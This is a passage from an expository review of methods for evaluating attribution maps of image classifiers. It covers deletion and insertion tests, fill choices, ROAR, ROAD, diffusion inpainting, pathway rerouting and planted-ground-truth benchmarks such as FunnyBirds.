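Integrated gradients shows how far this can distort a comparison. The method adds up the sensitivity of the class score to each pixel along a path from a black image to the photograph, and its maps tend to be speckled. *Beyond Output Faithfulness* (Zhang and McMillan, 2025) tested sixteen kinds of map on 3,000 ImageNet photographs for each of two networks, with black in place of missing pixels. On both networks, integrated gradients had the best deletion score and the worst insertion score. With VGG16, it scored 0.039 on deletion and 0.098 on insertion, compared with 0.130 and 0.473 for extremal perturbations. If its top pixels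 contained the main evidence, restoring them first should have restored the label quickly. More likely, blacking out scattered pixels disrupts recognition whether or not those pixels matter.

Replacing removed pixels with a less disruptive fill may not prevent this. The 2020 review *Explaining Deep Neural Networks and Beyond* used a simple inpainting algorithm to replace them. Removing pixels in the order ranked by integrated gradients still lowered the score fastest at first, but then the decline stalled. The review connects this pattern with adversarial examples.

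### When the test shares the method's fill

A test also favours methods that use the same fill as the test. Suppose a photograph has two regions of equal size. Replacing region A with grey lowers the class probability by 0.60, and blurring it lowers the probability by 0.35. For region B, the drops are 0.45 and 0.50. A method that searches with grey selects A, and one that searches with blur selects B. Each method scores higher than the other on the deletion test that uses its own fill, because it has already searched for the region where that fill causes the largest drop.

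In Ademi and colleagues' tests on portraits, each kind of map did best when the test used the same fill as the map. A correction for unnatural images may have a similar effect. *Resisting Out-of-Distribution Data Problem in Perturbation of XAI* applies its correction to both RISE and the deletion metric. With ResNet50, the corrected RISE improved on the original by 14% on the ordinary metric and by 25% on the corrected one. With VGG16, the gains were 7% and 16%. The corrected metric may be more sensitive to real improvements, or it may favor the corrected RISE because both use the same definition of a natural image.

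A method's ranking can depend on the fill colour used in the test, even when the method itself doesn't use that fill. *Black Box Explanation by Learning Image Exemplars in the Latent Feature Space* (2020) introduced ABELE and tested it by masking pixels in white, grey or black. ABELE was among the best performers with white and grey. With black, it only matched its competitors on small pictures of clothing and did poorly on handwritten digits. Images in both datasets normally have black backgrounds, so black was the most ordinary of the three fills.

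Some fills also make every map look worse. *Interpretable Representations in Explainable AI* (2020) compared eight ways of colouring superpixels. Filling each superpixel with its own average colour hid less information from the classifier than filling them all with any single colour, particularly when the superpixels were small. Deletion scores are therefore comparable only between tests that use the same fill.

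### ROAR

Hooker and colleagues deal with unfamiliar images by retraining the classifier. They call their test ROAR, for "remove and retrain":

1. Compute an attribution map for every training and test image.
2. In each image, replace the top 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of the pixels with the average colour.
3. Train a new network from random weights on the altered training images, and measure its accuracy on the altered test images.
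4. Repeat the training five times and average the results.

A larger drop in accuracy indicates a better map. Two controls rank pixels without using the classifier, one at random and one with a Sobel filter, which detects edges. Hooker and colleagues also ran the opposite test, keeping the top pixels and replacing the rest. From three datasets, they made 540 altered versions and trained five networks on each, or 2,700 in total. Few researchers have the computing power for this. *Improving Feature Attribution through Input-specific Network Pruning* (2019) needed 120 training runs to compare eight methods using ROAR, so it used the small CIFAR-10 images instead of ImageNet.

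The table gives ImageNet accuracy in both tests. Guided backpropagation is a variant of the gradient that discards negative signals. SmoothGrad averages the maps for many noisy copies of a photograph, and SmoothGrad-Squared squares each map before averaging.

| Ranking of pixels | Top 90% removed (lower is better) | Only top 10% kept (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad-Squared, gradient | 11.09% | 63.25% |
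| Random | 63.53% | 63.60% |
| Sobel edges | 65.94% | 65.79% |
| Gradient | 66.75% | 67.63% |
| Integrated gradients | 68.20% | 70.38% |
| Guided backpropagation | 70.38% | 71.03% |

In the removal test, integrated gradients does worse than a random guess, and SmoothGrad-Squared does far better. Hooker and colleagues base their conclusions on this test because the other test's scores are close together, which they take to mean that it distinguishes poorly between methods. But the two tests put these six rankings in exactly opposite orders, so at least one test must be measuring something other than the accuracy of the map.

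ROAR also evaluates a different network from the one the maps explain. Hooker and colleagues show why this matters with a test on artificial data, where only 4 of each data point's 16 inputs contained information about the label. They removed the 12 uninformative inputs first, which is the worst possible order. Accuracy soon fell without retraining, making this ranking look good, but with retraining it did not fall until all 12 were gone.

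Hooker and colleagues present this as a success for retraining, but all 16 inputs contain the same random noise in different amounts, so a linear model can use the twelve uninformative inputs to estimate that noise and subtract it from the other four. The original model therefore relied on the twelve, while a retrained model can cancel the noise using the four alone. ROAR measures how much information about the label remains in the data. *GANMEX* (2020) similarly says its scores indicate how well a method finds the key features of a dataset, rather than those of one particular model.

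Redundancy causes another difficulty because, if several groups of pixels contain the same information, accuracy may not fall until all of them are removed. Hooker and colleagues respond by testing several levels of removal and looking for a sudden drop. This method can reveal that redundant groups exist, but not which of them the original network used.

### Mask leakage and ROAD

Retraining also lets the new network learn from the mask. Suppose the task is to tell whether an object is on the left or right of a picture, and a good attribution map leads the test to grey out the object. The new network can infer the answer from the position of the grey patch, so its accuracy stays high and ROAR gives the good map a bad score. *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods* (Rong, Leemann and colleagues, 2022) uses this example to introduce mask leakage.

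They analyse it with mutual information, written I, which measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. With C for the class, M for the mask and x′ for the altered image,

I(x′; C) = I(x′; C | M) + I(M; C) − I(M; C | x′)

The left side determines how accurate the retrained network can be. On the right, I(x′; C | M) is the information about the class that the visible pixels add to the mask, which is what the test should measure. I(M; C) is the information about the class in the mask alone. The last term is the information about the class that the mask adds to the altered image. With a flat grey fill, the altered image already shows which pixels are missing, so the last term is zero and all the information about the class in the mask counts towards the result.

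To measure the leak, Rong and colleagues trained a network on the masks alone. On CIFAR-10, it reached almost 80% accuracy with masks from SmoothGrad applied to integrated gradients. A network given the full images reached 85%.

Leakage can explain part of the odd pattern in ROAR's ImageNet results. A mask based on Sobel edges roughly outlines what is in the photograph, so it helps a new network classify the image whether the test removes or keeps the top pixels. This fits the finding that accuracy was higher with Sobel masks than with random masks in both tests. Gradient maps often trace outlines too, so their masks may also leak information, which makes the finding that they are worse than random unreliable. Leakage can't explain why masking with SmoothGrad-Squared reduced accuracy to 11%, because leakage can only add information.

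Rong and colleagues' remedy is a fill that is harder to detect. They estimate each missing pixel from its eight neighbours, giving a weight of 1/6 to each of the four direct neighbours and 1/12 to each of the four diagonal ones. For example, if the direct neighbours have brightness 0.8, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.6, and the diagonal ones 0.9, 0.7, 0.7 and 0.5, the estimate is

2.8/6 + 2.8/12 = 0.70

The equations for adjacent missing pixels depend on each other, so they are solved together. A little random noise then hides the exact linear pattern. Rong and colleagues' test, ROAD ("remove and debias"), uses this fill without retraining.

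They compared rankings of eight attribution methods on CIFAR-10, using rank correlation, which is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones.

| Rankings compared | Fixed colour | Noisy interpolation |
|---|---|---|
| Most against least important first, with retraining | −0.01 | 0.61 |
| Most against least important first, without retraining | 0.01 | 0.58 |
| With against without retraining, most important first | 0.15 | 0.84 |
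| With against without retraining, least important first | 0.09 | 0.94 |

When removed pixels were filled with a fixed colour, reversing the order of removal gave an unrelated ranking of the attribution methods. SmoothGrad applied to integrated gradients was the worst of four related methods in one order and the best in the other. With the new fill, it was the best in both. Skipping retraining also hardly changed the ranking, and it reduced the time to test one method from 3,903 seconds for ROAR to 33 seconds.

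This is strong evidence that the fill caused much of the disagreement, but weaker evidence that the new rankings are right, because two versions of a test can agree by sharing a bias. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) reports that ROAR and ROAD share a persistent bias in how they treat blurry maps. *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) found a related effect with ROAR on CIFAR-10. Extremal perturbations and Grad-CAM did slightly better than the paper's own method, InputIBA, but smoothing the InputIBA maps brought all three to a similar level.

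Dependence between pixels could explain this. If isolated pixels are missing, a retrained network can infer most of what they contained from their neighbours. Removing a solid patch destroys more information. Part of the good result for extremal perturbations may therefore come from the required smoothness of their masks rather than from where the masks lie.

ROAD's fill is also an imperfect imitation of a photograph. Across a large hole, interpolation produces a soft gradient with some grain, so a missing wheel becomes a smooth patch much like a blur. *Geometric Remove-and-Retrain (GOAR)* (2024) adds that the technique works only on images because it relies on the correlation between neighbouring pixels.

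### Separating the fill from the order of removal

In *Decoupling Pixel Flipping and Occlusion Strategy for Consistent XAI Benchmarks*, Blücher and Vielhaben (2024) treat the fill for removed pixels and the order of removal as separate choices. Fills range from an average colour to the output of a diffusion model, and different fills can produce contradictory rankings. The rankings disagree further because some researchers remove the most important pixels first and others remove the least important first.

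Comparing both removal orders with the same fill can cancel some of the fill's effect. In an invented example, a map's curve with a grey fill has an area of 0.20 when the most important pixels are removed first and 0.45 when the least important are removed first. With an inpainter, the areas are 0.40 and 0.65. If we only remove the most important pixels first, where a smaller area is better, the map looks twice as good with grey, but the gap between the two orders is 0.25 with either fill. A random ranking has an average gap of zero with any fill, because reversing a random order produces another random order.

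The cancellation is complete only if the fill does equal damage in both orders, which is unlikely for a compact map. Removing the map's top pixels leaves a photograph with a small hole, while removing everything else leaves a small piece of photograph on a blank background, which is probably much less like the images the classifier was trained on.

### Inpainting a different object

Cohen and colleagues use Stable Diffusion to replace the removed pixels with a plausible alternative. Their test doesn't count every change of label. It asks whether the classifier switches to the label it originally ranked second:

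1. Find the classifier's top two labels for the photograph, and compute the attribution map for the top one.
2. Average the map over patches of 16 by 16 pixels, because Stable Diffusion handles isolated pixels badly.
3. Erase the highest-ranked 10% of patches and have Stable Diffusion fill them, using the name of the second label as the prompt.
4. Run the classifier. If the second label is now on top, the map scores w, a number between 0 and 1. Otherwise it scores 0.
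5. Repeat with larger shares of the image, up to 50%, and average over many photographs.

The weight w checks whether the new object caused the change:

w = |T′ ∩ (T ∪ M)| / |T′|

T′ contains the most important pixels for the second label in the new image, T contains the most important pixels for that label in the original, and M is the inpainted area. If 70 of the 100 pixels in T′ lie inside M or T, w is 0.7.

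Cohen and colleagues judge a test by how clearly it separates attribution methods from random maps, after rescaling the scores to between 0 and 1. For ResNet-50, the average distance was 0.49 with inpainting, 0.43 with blur, 0.26 with deleted pixels and 0.22 with the average colour. For VGG, it was 0.55 with inpainting and 0.42 with blur. For a vision transformer, inpainting did no better than blur, which Cohen and colleagues attribute to the transformer's greater tolerance of unusual images.

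Separation from random maps is a limited criterion because random maps consist of scattered patches, so a test that simply rewarded compact maps would also separate them well. This test may reward compactness to some extent, since Stable Diffusion needs a reasonably large hole to paint a new object. A method could also exploit the weight by returning the same map for every image and label. It would always get w = 1 when the label switched, because T′ and T would be identical.

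Cohen and colleagues selected photographs for which their inpainting test and an older test ranked different maps higher. They asked 22 people which map better matched the image and the classifier's label. Across 656 responses, people overwhelmingly chose the map that the inpainting test ranked higher. This shows that the inpainting test agrees better with people's expectations, but as in the pointing game, those expectations may differ from what the classifier used.

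Kiourti, Singh and colleagues (2025) also use a generative model for evaluation in *Rethinking Robustness*, but they test whether similar inputs receive similar maps, so a method whose maps are consistently wrong can still pass.

The standing of SmoothGrad shows how little the repaired tests agree:

| Test | Result for SmoothGrad |
|---|---|
| Blank, blurred or average-colour fill, no retraining (Cohen and colleagues) | First on convolutional networks |
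| ROAR (Hooker and colleagues) | Worse than or equal to a random ranking |
| ROAD (Rong and colleagues) | First among four versions of integrated gradients |
| Stable Diffusion inpainting (Cohen and colleagues) | Behind Grad-CAM or FullGrad on convolutional networks |

The studies used different networks, images and versions of SmoothGrad, so the fill does not explain every difference in their results. Cohen and colleagues' two results are the most comparable because they come from the same study. Cohen and colleagues suspect that SmoothGrad's scattered maps did well with the older fills by making the images unfamiliar to the network.

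### Pathway rerouting

All these tests measure only the classifier's output. An altered photograph of a car can still be classified as "car" because of internal features that contributed little to the original prediction. Zhang and McMillan call this pathway rerouting.

To see whether the insertion metric rewards it, they built Ensemble Quantile Optimization (EQO), which maximises the metric directly. EQO searches for masks that keep 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% and 90% of the photograph, with each mask contained in the next larger one. It raises the class score and penalises masks of the wrong area, much like the search for extremal perturbations, but it doesn't require smooth masks. The attribution map is the average of the five masks.

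Zhang and McMillan then test whether the score depends on the original features:

1. Run the network on the intact photograph and switch off the channel, in a late layer, whose loss lowers the class probability most. Repeat until the probability is less than half its original value.
2. Run the insertion test again with the same channels switched off.
3. Divide the new insertion score by the original one to get the ratio ρ.

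A high ρ means that the network's predictions for the altered images depend very little on the channels that supported the original prediction. The table also includes EQO with ClipGrad, a filter that blocks any search step that would move the network's activations further from their values for the intact photograph.

| Method | Insertion, VGG16 | Insertion, ResNet50 | ρ, VGG16 | ρ, ResNet50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
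| RISE | 0.431 | 0.480 | 0.357 | 0.382 |
| Extremal perturbations | 0.473 | 0.516 | 0.368 | 0.408 |
| EQO | 0.729 | 0.849 | 0.793 | 0.822 |
| EQO with ClipGrad | 0.512 | 0.590 | 0.360 | 0.422 |

EQO has by far the best insertion scores, but it keeps about 80% of them with the original channels switched off, while the intact photograph keeps less than half of its class probability. Switching off the same number of random channels leaves ρ at about 0.995 for all methods, so the channels that Zhang and McMillan select matter.

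When given a completely black image and a target class, EQO produced patterns that made the convolutional networks predict that class in 92.8% to 100% of cases, although the image contained no evidence for any class. With ClipGrad, the rate for VGG16 and ResNet50 was 0.1%.

These results support the concern that an unrestricted search finds patterns that exploit the classifier. They are moderately reassuring about extremal perturbations, whose ρ is close to that of RISE, which does not optimise a mask. Deletion, a second output-based metric, would also have raised suspicion about EQO, which had the worst scores in the ImageNet comparison.

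The new check also has weaknesses. Like the channel masks in Fong and colleagues' work, it involves extrapolation inside the network. For a vision transformer, Zhang and McMillan hid image patches instead of switching off channels, and EQO's ratio of 0.453 was slightly lower than those of two established methods. They tested the exploit with black, blurred and plain-coloured fills, and note that ROAD's fill or more natural perturbations might limit it.

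### Planted ground truth

Another approach is to build a classifier whose important features are known in advance. Yang and Kim (2019), in *Benchmarking Attribution Methods with Relative Feature Importance*, cut objects out of photographs and pasted them into scenes at random positions. They made 1,000 images for each combination of ten kinds of object and ten kinds of scene, or 100,000 in total. They trained one network to name the object and another to name the scene.

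Removing the objects reduced the object network's accuracy from 91.1% to 9.7%, about the level of guessing, while the scene network's accuracy rose from 94.0% to 95.5%. An accurate map should therefore assign more importance to the object for the object network than for the scene network. Yang and Kim measure this difference and also count how often the scene network's map assigns less importance to a pasted object than to the scenery it covers.

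A third measure uses a dog pasted into a scene, with its pixels adjusted until the network's class scores return almost to their original values. The reasoning is that an accurate map should hardly change in that area, because the dog has almost no overall effect. Most of the methods tested failed because they highlighted the dog much more strongly in over 80% of the images. Grad-CAM and the plain gradient were the exceptions. The plain gradient also did well at assigning less importance to pasted objects than to the scenery, but it showed little difference between the two networks. The ranking of methods therefore depends on the measure, even with planted features.

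The dog test is flawed because effects can cancel. If the dog's head lowers a score and its altered legs raise it by the same amount, the total effect is zero even though the network responded to both, so a map that highlights the dog could be accurate. The comparison between the two networks is more convincing because it relies on a large, measured difference in what they depend on.

Yang and Kim acknowledge that success on pasted images doesn't guarantee accurate maps of real photographs, but they argue that a method that fails this easier test will probably fail harder ones too. Their ground truth is also coarse. It shows that the scene network depends on the scene more than the object, but not how much credit a bed should get compared with the bedroom wall behind it.

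*FunnyBirds* (Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth, 2023) measures the importance of individual parts more directly by using artificial birds. It can generate a bird without its beak, for example, so there is no hole to fill, and then compare the classifier's output with and without the part. This gives much more precise control over what changes, although the birds are simpler than real ones. But if the beak and the feet are each enough to identify the species, it is still unclear how to divide the credit between them.
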